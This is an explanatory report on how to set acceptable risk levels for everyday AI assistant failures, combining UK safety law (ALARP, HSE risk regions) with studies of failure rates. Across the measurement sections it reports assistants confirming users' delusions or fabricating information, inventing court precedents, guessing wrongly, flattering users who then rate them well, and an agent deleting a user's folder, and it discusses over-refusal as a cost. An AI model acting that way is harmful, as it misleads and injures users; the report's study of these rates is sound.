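# Setting an acceptable level of risk for everyday AI assistant failures

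## What is an acceptable risk, and which AI failures count as everyday ones?

More than a billion people use AI assistants, which are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions, give advice and carry out tasks. Every day these assistants give some wrong answers and bad advice, respond poorly to some people in distress, and take some actions their users didn't want. No developer knows how to eliminate these failures, so companies and regulators have to decide which to accept and which to act on.

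Other industries have long faced this problem. Cars, medicines and ladders all hurt people at a fairly steady rate, and society keeps using them while trying to make them safer. The background risk level is the continuing rate of harm from ordinary use that society tolerates without acting on each case. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the familiar example of traffic, which killed more than 5,000 people a year, yet everyone kept using the roads.

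### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards and risks, usually using the definitions in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write international standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so frequent bruises and a rare death can both be risks worth attention.

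ISO/IEC break the probability into parts, and the parts carry over well to AI assistants. Take an assistant that sometimes gives the wrong dose for a medicine. Nobody comes to harm unless someone asks about a dose, the assistant gets it wrong, and the person swallows the tablets before a label or a pharmacist puts the mistake right. As a formula:

number of people harmed = exposure × failure rate × share of failures that lead to harm

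Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could happen, which here means conversations about doses. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. (The formula assumes that each harmful failure hurts one person.)

Almost anything can look safe if its risk is averaged over people or situations that aren't exposed to it. HSE used the example of hang-gliding. The average Briton has a one in twenty million chance of dying in a hang-glider, but this figure is meaningless because hardly any Britons go hang-gliding. The figure that matters is the risk to those who do. Similarly, if a company counts conversations about recipes and spreadsheets when it calculates how often its assistant gets doses wrong, the rate will be very small and fairly useless, because those conversations don't involve doses.

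Two further measures are individual risk, the chance that a particular person is harmed in a given period, and population harm, the total number of people harmed in that period. Population harm differs from "societal risk", a term that HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) uses only for many deaths in a single event, such as a rail crash or an explosion. A thousand poisonings in a thousand separate homes would be a large population harm but not a societal risk in that sense. HSE observed in the earlier document that people tend to take scattered deaths less seriously than a single accident that kills the same number. Everyday AI failures are scattered, so public alarm is a poor guide to how much harm they do.

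What counts as harm is less settled. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) notes that engineers traditionally counted physical damage and have more recently added damage to psychological health, while some writers on AI also include discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions. Habli takes these wider problems seriously whether or not they are called safety issues, but the established methods he wants to build on deal with physical and psychological harm. For everyday failures, it makes sense to add loss of money and data, since a bad answer about tax or a deleted folder can cause someone serious loss without affecting their health.

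### What "safe" means

Every product carries some risk, so ISO/IEC say that the many people who take "safe" to mean that nothing can go wrong misunderstand the term. The modern definition of "safe" owes much to William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which grew out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. In *Public safety*, an editorial in *Physics Today*, Davis (1976) drew the book's main lesson for scientists, which is that they can measure or estimate a risk but cannot determine that something is safe. It is up to the public or its representatives to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

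Standards bodies took up the same idea. The first edition of the ISO/IEC guide defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and the 2014 edition defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Habli's definition of AI safety adds "caused by the use of AI" to the end of the older wording.

Law has taken the same approach. Under the European Union's general law on consumer products, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a product is safe if its normal or foreseeable use brings no risk, or only the minimum risks that are compatible with its use and acceptable under a high standard of consumer protection. The US Supreme Court addressed the question in a 1980 case about benzene, an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia. The federal workplace safety agency wanted to cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from ten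 parts per million to one, though it had not found that ten was dangerous. It presumed that a carcinogen has no safe level, so its policy was to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

The court struck down the new limit. Four justices held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that the agency first had to find a significant risk. Three of the four also gave two reference points. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour killed one person in a thousand, a reasonable person might well want something done. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and the disputed benzene risk fell between them. According to industry testimony, the existing limit would lead to at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, or roughly one in 90,000 per worker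 per year. The three justices did not say whether that would be significant. They left that judgement to the agency and faulted it for not having made it.

ISO/IEC treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms, but HSE distinguishes them. For HSE, accepting a risk means being prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". Tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. HSE adds that a society can tolerate a risk that some of its members would never agree to. This distinction underlies HSE's framework, which sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable.

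A company that regards its assistant's rate of wrong medical answers as acceptable can stop working on it, but if the rate is only tolerable, the company has to keep measuring it and act when a better model or a cheap safeguard becomes available. ISO/IEC also want the tolerable level reviewed as technology improves, so their disagreement with HSE is partly about terminology. EU product law is more lenient in one respect. It does not class a product as dangerous solely because a higher level of safety is feasible or a less risky product is on sale.

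Whether a risk is acceptable depends on more than its size. HSE put the risk of death from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend at about one in a hundred per year. Hardly anyone would call that safe, but climbers accept it because they want to climb. Fischhoff (1994) argues in *Acceptable Risk* that nobody should judge a technology's risks apart from its benefits, or without hearing the people who may be exposed. It also matters who gets the benefit. Sven Ove Hansson observes in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that it makes a difference whether I expose myself or somebody else to a danger to earn myself a fortune, even if the danger is the same size.

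AI assistants make the judgement harder because they have no single purpose. The ISO/IEC guide's procedure starts with the likely users, the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which works for a single-purpose product such as a ladder. Habli argues that developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose, which leaves engineers and regulators without concrete safety requirements to test against. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse of these systems remain immature. Because the same model can give both a wrong film date and a wrong insulin dose, one acceptable failure rate for "the assistant" would mean very little.

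### Four kinds of everyday failure

An everyday failure happens in ordinary use, without anyone intending harm, and affects one person or a few people at a time. Habli notes that engineers treat maliciously caused harm as a security event instead of an accident. Catastrophes are too large to count as everyday failures, and some laws now define them separately.

| Kind of failure | Example | How it can end harmlessly | How it can end in harm |
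|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | The assistant gives the wrong deadline for a tax return | The user checks the tax office's website | The user files late and pays a fine |
| Harmful advice | The assistant recommends rest and an antacid for chest pain | The pain was heartburn | The user is having a heart attack and reaches hospital too late |
| Poor handling of a distressed user | A user writes that life is not worth living, and the assistant replies with productivity tips | The user rings a friend | The user gives up looking for help and attempts suicide |
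| Unwanted action by an assistant acting as an agent, meaning one that can send, buy or delete things for the user | A user asks for a tidier inbox, and the assistant deletes a folder of messages | The user restores the folder | The only copy of a contract is gone |

These kinds of failure sometimes overlap. Bad advice often rests on a false statement, but a crash diet can be a terrible idea for the teenager who asked even if everything the assistant says about it is true. A poor response to distress may contain no falsehoods or advice and fail only because it misses what the person was telling the assistant.

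In each row, the failure is the same in both endings. Most failures injure nobody, because the user notices the mistake, never acts on it, or acts on it where little is at stake. An assistant that gets 2% of medical questions wrong in a test therefore doesn't necessarily hurt 2% of the people who ask. Harmless failures still matter, though. The antacid advice was just as bad when the pain turned out to be heartburn, and it could injure the next person who receives it.

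Someone may also come to harm after a conversation in which the assistant did nothing wrong, and a person already in crisis might have come to harm anyway. Habli points out that causes and effects are difficult to trace because these models are opaque and there are many other influences around them. So a tally of tragedies that followed a conversation with an AI assistant does not measure the harm that assistants cause, because it can miss cases that nobody connected with an assistant and include others that would have happened without one.

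### Why scale makes the question hard

Suppose a failure affects one user in a million each week. Any one person is very unlikely to experience it in a given week, but among one billion users it happens 1,000 times a week, or 52,000 times a year.

Now suppose that the failure is a wrong medicine dose, that users ask about doses ten million times a week, and that one wrong dose in a hundred makes somebody ill. (These numbers are invented for the sake of the arithmetic; measured failure rates vary a great deal with the task.) The same situation then has several honest descriptions:

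- One user in a million receives a wrong dose in a given week.
- One answer about doses in 10,000 is wrong.
- Ten people fall ill each week, which makes 520 a year.
- An average user's chance of falling ill this way is about one in 1.9 million per year.

A company would probably prefer to quote the last figure and a newspaper the 520, and neither would be lying. The risk to each user is tiny but the harm across the population is not, and more measurement won't settle which of them should determine whether the risk is acceptable. Someone who takes six medicines and asks about them every day also has a far higher risk than the average user, just as the hang-glider pilot has a far higher risk than the average person.

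The justices' example of chlorinated water shows how easy it is to overlook scale. The one-in-a-billion odds of death were for a single drink. If a billion people each took one such drink a day, each day's drinking would cause about one death. Similarly, HSE put the chance of being killed by lightning at one in ten million per year and called the risk negligible, which it is for an individual. Among a billion people, the same risk would mean 100 deaths a year.

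Unlike lightning strikes, AI assistant failures can all come from one company. A doctor with a bad habit can harm only that doctor's patients, but a single model may answer hundreds of millions of people. HSE made a related point about power stations, where identical back-up components give no protection against a design fault because they all share it. Likewise, a flaw in a widely used model appears wherever people ask the same question. But one correction can also reach every user at once, so the small risk to each person is a weaker reason for leaving a known flaw uncorrected.

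### Two ways to set the line wrongly

A limit that is too lax allows preventable harm. If a simple check against a reliable list of doses would have caught most of the wrong answers, then most of those 520 illnesses happened because nobody added that check.

A limit that is too strict takes away help people would otherwise get. The surest way to stop an assistant giving wrong doses is to make it refuse every question about medicines. In the example above, that would prevent 1,000 wrong answers a week but also remove 9,999,000 right ones. Some people would find the right answer on the packet or ask a pharmacist. Others would guess, and some of their guesses would be worse than the assistant's answers. ISO/IEC warn designers not to reduce one risk in a way that creates another intolerable one. HSE likewise counts the benefits people forgo among the costs of a safety measure.

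Harm from bad advice is easier to see than harm from a refusal. Someone who follows bad advice and ends up in hospital can complain, sue or talk to a reporter, but someone who comes to harm after getting no answer may never connect the two, and no incident report will mention the refusal. This gives companies and regulators a reason to lean towards strictness even where it does more damage overall. Commercial pressure can push the other way, since users tend to dislike an assistant that keeps refusing.

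There can still be good reasons to lean toward caution. In the benzene case, three of the justices were willing to let the agency make cautious assumptions where the science was uncertain, and so risk "overprotection, rather than underprotection", as long as reputable scientific opinion supported those assumptions. That seems right for cancer, where the harm is grave and irreversible. It seems much less clearly right for an assistant that answers questions about medicines, because overprotecting patients may itself hurt them.

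## How often do AI assistants fail in ordinary use?

Very few published figures about AI assistants measure how often they fail in the conversations people actually have, which is what a limit on everyday failures would need. Most of the figures are percentages, and it is easy to misread what they are percentages of. Some are the share of people who are in trouble, while others are error rates on questions that researchers picked because models tend to get them wrong.

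### Users in distress

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15%, including some of the same people, seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. In *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users at the time, 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania.

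OpenAI's figures estimate how many users are in distress, which is exposure in the formula above, not how often ChatGPT fails. Someone who describes a plan to end their life counts toward the 0.15% whether ChatGPT gives a kind reply with a crisis line's number or a terrible one. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress either. Platformer points out that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so many users would be in distress whatever ChatGPT did.

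Even the published share of users who show signs of being suicidal is uncertain. OpenAI explains that when something is this rare, a detector that catches most of the real cases will also flag many people who are fine. If a detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the users who weren't suicidal, those mistakes alone would come to about 0.1% of all users, two-thirds of the published figure. The share also depends on whether users or messages are counted. Signs of suicidal thoughts appear in 0.05% of messages, even though that count also includes implicit signs.

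OpenAI reported separately on how well ChatGPT replied in difficult conversations. It put together more than 1,000 of these for each subject, and an automated grader checked the replies against the company's own guidelines. An updated version of GPT-5, then the default model, complied in 91% of the conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Compliance rose from 27% to 92% in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and from 50% to 97% in those about emotional reliance.

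The 9% failure rate comes from test conversations that OpenAI chose because they were especially likely to draw bad replies. OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use. Multiplying 9% by 1.2 million people therefore doesn't give a valid estimate of how many suicidal users ChatGPT fails each week.

OpenAI did study ordinary use, but it published only the relative improvement, estimating that replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its guidelines 65% less often than before. The failure rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant reply a week, 42,000 replies a week would still fall short in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

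Experts also sometimes disagree about what counts as a poor reply. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. These were hard cases, and agreement may well be higher on routine ones. But a limit of 1% poor replies would be difficult to enforce if experts disagree about a quarter of the replies.

### Distress that comes out gradually

Many people in a crisis never say so plainly. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested whether the way a user reveals distress matters. With three mental health support workers in London, they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, each at three levels of seriousness. The user asks for help with everyday things, such as replying to a friend or making dinner from pasta and an egg, and drops five hints that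 something is wrong. One of the mildest is "sorry slow, not sleeping well".

The user gave all five hints in the 21st message in some conversations, and one hint every five messages, ending with the 21st, in others. Everything else the user wrote stayed the same. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models and graded the reply to the 21st message on a five-step scale, from ignoring the distress to dealing with the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers decided how strong a reply each scenario needed, and the researchers used the weaker standard where they differed.

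| Model | Met the standard, hints together | Met the standard, hints spread out | At least suggested getting support, hints spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

All six models did worse when the hints were spread out, and four almost never met the standard. The support workers hardly changed their expectations. Only one of them, in one scenario, thought a weaker reply would be acceptable.

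The last column shows that the failure rate depends heavily on how failure is defined. When the hints were spread out, GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 3% of conversations but suggested some kind of support in 71%. Its failure rate is therefore 97% by the support workers' standard, or 29% if a gentle suggestion to talk to someone is enough.

Neither number measures how often assistants fail in ordinary use, because every conversation outside the control group contained warning signs. The researchers also tested the models through a developer interface, with extended reasoning switched off and without the standing instructions and extra safety filters that companies add to their apps, so the apps might do better. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the replies, and a researcher who independently graded 80 of them agreed with it closely. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released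 newer models. Still, these limitations don't easily explain the gap between the first two columns, because the user disclosed the same things in both. A company that tests only explicit crises could report a score above 90% and miss this kind of failure.

### A rate from real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a failure rate in ordinary use. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, Claude's developer, and the team used a tool that let them study the conversations without reading them individually.

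They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning ones that could distort a person's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the potential in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, letting a small factual error pass is mild, and going along with a questionable belief is moderate. Confirming a delusion is severe, for instance by telling a user who suspects a government plot that they are right, or giving them fabricated information.

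About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) showed severe potential for distorted beliefs. Severe ratings for moral judgements and for actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Only the first figure is clearly a failure rate, because the other two scales mostly measure how much the user hands over to Claude. A conversation in which someone asks Claude to settle every moral question can get a high rating even if Claude's replies are sensible.

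The average also hides large differences between subjects, so it is a poor guide to the risk for the people most exposed. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. It appeared in under 1% of conversations about software development, which made up around 40% of the total.

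Sharma and colleagues imagined a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which they consider a conservative number. At Claude's rates, about 76,000 of those conversations would involve severe potential for distorted beliefs, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. These estimates assume that other assistants and their users resemble Claude and its users in one week of December, so the true numbers for any particular assistant could be much higher or lower.

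Besides measuring the potential for harm, the researchers looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have taken on a distorted belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. In 0.018%, a user had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice often don't come back to say so.

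In a check against human raters, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human's. But the scale has only four levels, and a person might rate as moderate a conversation that the model rated severe. The first filter also missed roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. The 0.076% figure is therefore best read as somewhere near one in a thousand.

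User feedback would be a poor substitute. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. People evidently like being told they are right, so a company that looked only at user ratings might mistake this kind of failure for a success.

### Harmful advice

Advice can be dangerous even when it is technically correct. Resetting a hacked phone is normally sensible, but if the hacker is a violent ex-partner, a reset can destroy evidence and alert him. In September 2025, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues put 50 questions from Reddit posts by stalking victims to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two chatbots made for survivors of abuse (*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, 2026).

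Of the 250 answers, 49 (19.6%) contained damaging guidance. The researchers applied this label to any answer with at least one dangerous recommendation, however good the rest was. For example, Claude and GPT-5 suggested unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover old messages, without mentioning the risk of renewed contact. The researchers also found damaging guidance in 17.3% of the relevant web pages that Google returned for the same questions. They excluded irrelevant pages but counted every chatbot answer, so the two percentages don't show which source is safer.

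The rate of one in five is compatible with the one in 1,300 from Claude's real conversations, despite the large gap. Tabassum and colleagues counted only questions about a subject in which standard advice often backfires. Sharma and colleagues looked for a different failure and counted conversations of every kind, including requests to fix code. Neither rate can therefore be used to estimate the other. The stalking study is also small, covers models that are now more than a year old, and doesn't show whether anyone followed the advice.

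Surveys produce another kind of rate, the share of users who have ever had a given experience. Peart and colleagues cite a poll of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of those users, 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis. Someone who has had 500 conversations has had 500 chances to get a bad answer, so the rate per conversation could be much lower than 11%. The poll also relies on people's memories and on their own judgment of what was harmful.

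### False statements

The main public measurements of factual errors come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs one called AA-Omniscience, which lets a model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the correct answer. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

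The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly on the questions it doesn't answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the remaining 42%, so it gave a wrong answer to just under 5% of all the questions. A model that also answered 58% correctly but guessed wrongly on half of the rest would have got 21% wrong.

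The large gap between leading models suggests that guessing depends on a model's training as well as its factual knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the test for factual knowledge but still guessed more than half the time when it lacked the answer. This is encouraging for anyone setting a limit, because a company can probably reduce wrong answers without waiting for a more knowledgeable model. The model would then reply "I don't know" more often, including in some cases where its guess would have been right.

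The test's questions are much harder than the ones most people ask. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, it removed the questions that models could already answer reliably. Someone who asks when a film came out should expect far fewer errors than the test results suggest.

AI models still get some easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right every time across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question.

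Given four attempts, all five models could answer correctly at least once, so their failures came from inconsistency more than from inability. One correct answer in a company's tests therefore doesn't guarantee that the next user will get it too. These rates overstate the errors in ordinary use, because the researchers built the questions from ones that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which many everyday questions don't need.

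### Invented court cases

Courts provide a rare public record of false statements by AI assistants that users didn't catch. Assistants sometimes invent legal precedents, and lawyers or people representing themselves cite them in court documents without checking. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) found that these lawyers and litigants were most often using chatbots.

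Several people track court cases involving AI hallucinations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) describes a database of these decisions created by the researcher Damien Charlotin. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites a public tracker that had identified 1,598 American cases with invented citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. That figure is secondhand, and the total will have grown since. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched only judgments published in 2026 and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Its count includes fictitious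 case law, undisclosed AI use and other problems.

Some of these cases involved large sums. Voss mentions an American court that ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they cited 15 nonexistent cases. In a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister in London based an argument on a ruling that an AI had made up.

The counts can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many court documents people wrote with an assistant's help. They also leave out invented cases that lawyers caught before filing and those that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. An eightfold rise in a year could mean that assistants invent cases more often, but it could just as easily mean that more people use them for legal work or that judges have learned to check. Models could even have improved over the same period.

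### Unwanted actions by agents

Developers test agents in staged situations before release. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Opus 5.5 behaved better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in Anthropic's automated audit of about 2,000 scenarios. A company can use an audit like this to check whether a new model is an improvement on the last one.

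To tell a user how likely an agent is to delete the wrong folder, a company would have to know how many real tasks its agents carried out, and in how many of them they deleted, bought or sent something the user didn't want. The first number is in the company's records, but the second is harder to get, since a user may not discover a missing file for months and may then blame themselves.

### Which rates could support a limit?

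The most usable failure rate is for endorsing delusions or giving people fabricated information, because Sharma and colleagues counted these failures in real conversations. That rate covers only one assistant for one week, so a regulator would want the same measurement from other companies before setting a limit for all of them.

OpenAI probably has a usable failure rate for replies to people in distress, but its post doesn't include it. The company could hardly have estimated that failures fell 65% in ordinary use without estimating the rate before and after. Outsiders would learn more from those two rates than from another test score.

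Benchmarks and staged audits can detect when a new model is worse than its predecessor, which is a useful trigger for action, but they can't measure how many people receive a wrong answer or have an assistant do something they didn't want. Rates of harmful advice exist only for narrow subjects such as stalking.

Evidence about deaths is still anecdotal. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their child's death. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. Cases like these don't show how common such deaths are, but they may justify fixing a particular fault immediately, before the rate is known.

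## How does UK safety law decide that a risk is low enough?

Under British safety law, whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. Safety engineers call a risk that has reached this point "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The law rarely sets a permitted rate of harm. This approach suits AI assistants in one respect, because work on reducing a risk can begin before anyone has measured it well. But it leaves a lot of room for argument about how much safety is enough, and the British and United States governments are now trying to reduce that uncertainty for nuclear power.

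### A death in a coal mine

Joseph Edwards was walking along an underground roadway at Marine Colliery in Wales when part of its side fell and killed him. The rock had looked strong, but a fossilised tree inside it had left a slippery surface that didn't bind to the surrounding rock. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine's owner had to make the roof and sides of every roadway secure. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless they could prove that securing them was not reasonably practicable.

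The National Coal Board, which owned the mine, argued that there had been no sign of a defect, and that if it had to shore up this roadway, it would have to shore up every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Only some roadways needed support, and the Board had never weighed the cost of supporting those against the danger of leaving them unsupported.

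Lord Justice Asquith said that the Board should have weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An owner must do this before the accident, and may leave the risk alone only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

The test therefore favours safety from the start, and the owner has to prove that doing nothing is justified. The cost of fixing everything isn't enough to prove that. An AI company would repeat the Board's mistake if it refused to check medicine doses against a reliable list because it can't check every answer its assistant gives.

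The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applied the "reasonably practicable" standard to employers in general, and to risks to the public as well as to workers. According to HSE, employers may consider the cost of a precaution, but they must err on the side of safety.

### Three regions

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk is tolerable. HSE published them in 1988, revised them in 1992 after an inquiry into another station, Hinkley Point C, and extended them to all industries in 2001.

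The guidelines divide risks into three regions. Risks above an upper limit are unacceptable, and HSE won't allow them in any ordinary circumstances, even if meeting the limit would put the employer out of business. Risks below that limit are tolerable once the employer has made them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Employers whose risks are just under the limit have to spend a great deal even for a small improvement, while those with risks near the bottom of the tolerable region may not have to spend anything. Risks in the lowest region are broadly acceptable, and inspectors don't normally ask employers to reduce them further.

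An employer who can cheaply reduce a risk still has to do so, even if the risk is broadly acceptable. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a government-commissioned report on how to build nuclear plants faster, notes that ALARP is law but regions such as "broadly acceptable" are only regulators' policy.

HSE marked the boundaries with yearly risks of death:

| Yearly risk of death | What it marks | What HSE compared it with |
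|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should face for much of their working lives | The riskier jobs in risky industries, such as mining at the coalface |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should face from a large industrial plant | The average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | A stricter benchmark for the public near new nuclear power stations | The level that the Hinkley Point inquiry had proposed |
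| 1 in a million | The top of the broadly acceptable region | The risk of being electrocuted at home |

HSE based the limit for workers on the risks they already tolerated. It found that only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, ran a risk of more than about 1 in 1,000. It then made the limit for the public ten times stricter. HSE didn't calculate the factor of ten, but it observed that people accept much less risk from other people's activities than from their own.

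HSE considered a one in a million annual risk of death too low to change how anyone behaves. At the time, a 20-year-old man in Britain had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within a year, so an extra one in a million chance would have raised his risk by about 0.1%.

These numbers are conventions. HSE used the risks that people were living with in the 1980s as a guide to what they would tolerate. This is debatable, because a miner who takes a dangerous job when there is no other work hasn't really endorsed the danger. The comparisons also go out of date when roads or mines become safer. HSE itself wrote that final judgements belong to the people who have to bear the risks.

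Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, suggested that the average risk to workers at a plant shouldn't exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make this a standard because the average depends on who counts as a worker. A plant could meet the limit by counting temporary staff, or people who never go near radiation.

All four numbers concern one person's risk of death. HSE has a separate criterion for single accidents that kill many people, and the table gives no limit for injuries, lost money or psychological harm.

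### Good practice comes first

Few employers ever calculate whether a risk is as low as one in a million. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the regulator can decide the great majority of cases by looking at established good practice, meaning precautions that HSE and the people affected have discussed and agreed are reasonable. For example, a workshop that puts the usual guard on a saw doesn't need to estimate how many injuries the guard will prevent.

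This makes the duty workable for small firms and stops large ones from arguing their way out of ordinary precautions. HSE tells its inspectors that a cost-benefit analysis can't be the sole argument for an ALARP decision, and that an employer can't use one to undermine existing standards. The analysis is for cases where good practice doesn't exist, is out of date or doesn't fit the situation.

But good practice can lag behind the evidence. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), a woman who had worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory from 1971 to 1989 claimed the noise there had damaged her hearing. The noise was between 85 and 90 decibels, and an official code of practice from 1972 recommended a limit of 90. The Supreme Court ruled for the employers by three votes to two. The majority judged "safe" and "reasonably practicable" by the general knowledge and standards of the time,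 and thought employers could rely on the code until the late 1980s. The dissenting judges thought the code itself and other material available by 1976 should have warned employers that some people could lose hearing below 90 decibels.

The majority's view is fair to an ordinary employer, who can't be expected to do original research on hearing. It would be much less convincing if applied to a company that knows more about the hazard than the people who wrote the code.

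### A worked example

Sometimes the weighing is obvious. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, in HSE's example, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not be. For harder cases, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry copy of HSE's draft guidance, gives a formula. An employer can reject a safety measure if:

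cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The disproportion factor is the number of pounds that an employer must be willing to spend for each pound's worth of safety. HSE's checklist applies it to a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE valued preventing one death at £1,336,800, so the benefit from preventing deaths is:

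20 deaths × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 per year × 25 years = £6,684

Preventing the injuries adds about £2,600, for a total of roughly £9,300. Because an explosion would be serious, HSE uses a disproportion factor of 10, about the highest it expects. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk, and it would have to justify using a smaller factor.

The value of preventing a death is the sum of what many people would pay for a small improvement in their own safety, not a price for which anyone may kill a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay £13.37 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay about £1.3 million to prevent one expected death. The figure in this example is more than 20 years old. In January, the pipeline operators' association, UKOPA, updated the figure in its own guide, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis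 to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026).

The company would have to spend only up to £93,000 to prevent an explosion that could kill 20 people because the explosion is so unlikely. If the true chance were ten times higher, at 1 in 10,000 per year, the limit would be £930,000. An error in the estimated probability can therefore matter as much as the whole disproportion factor, so HSE wants employers to vary their assumptions and check whether the conclusion still holds. Most estimates of harm from AI assistants are currently too uncertain to pass that test.

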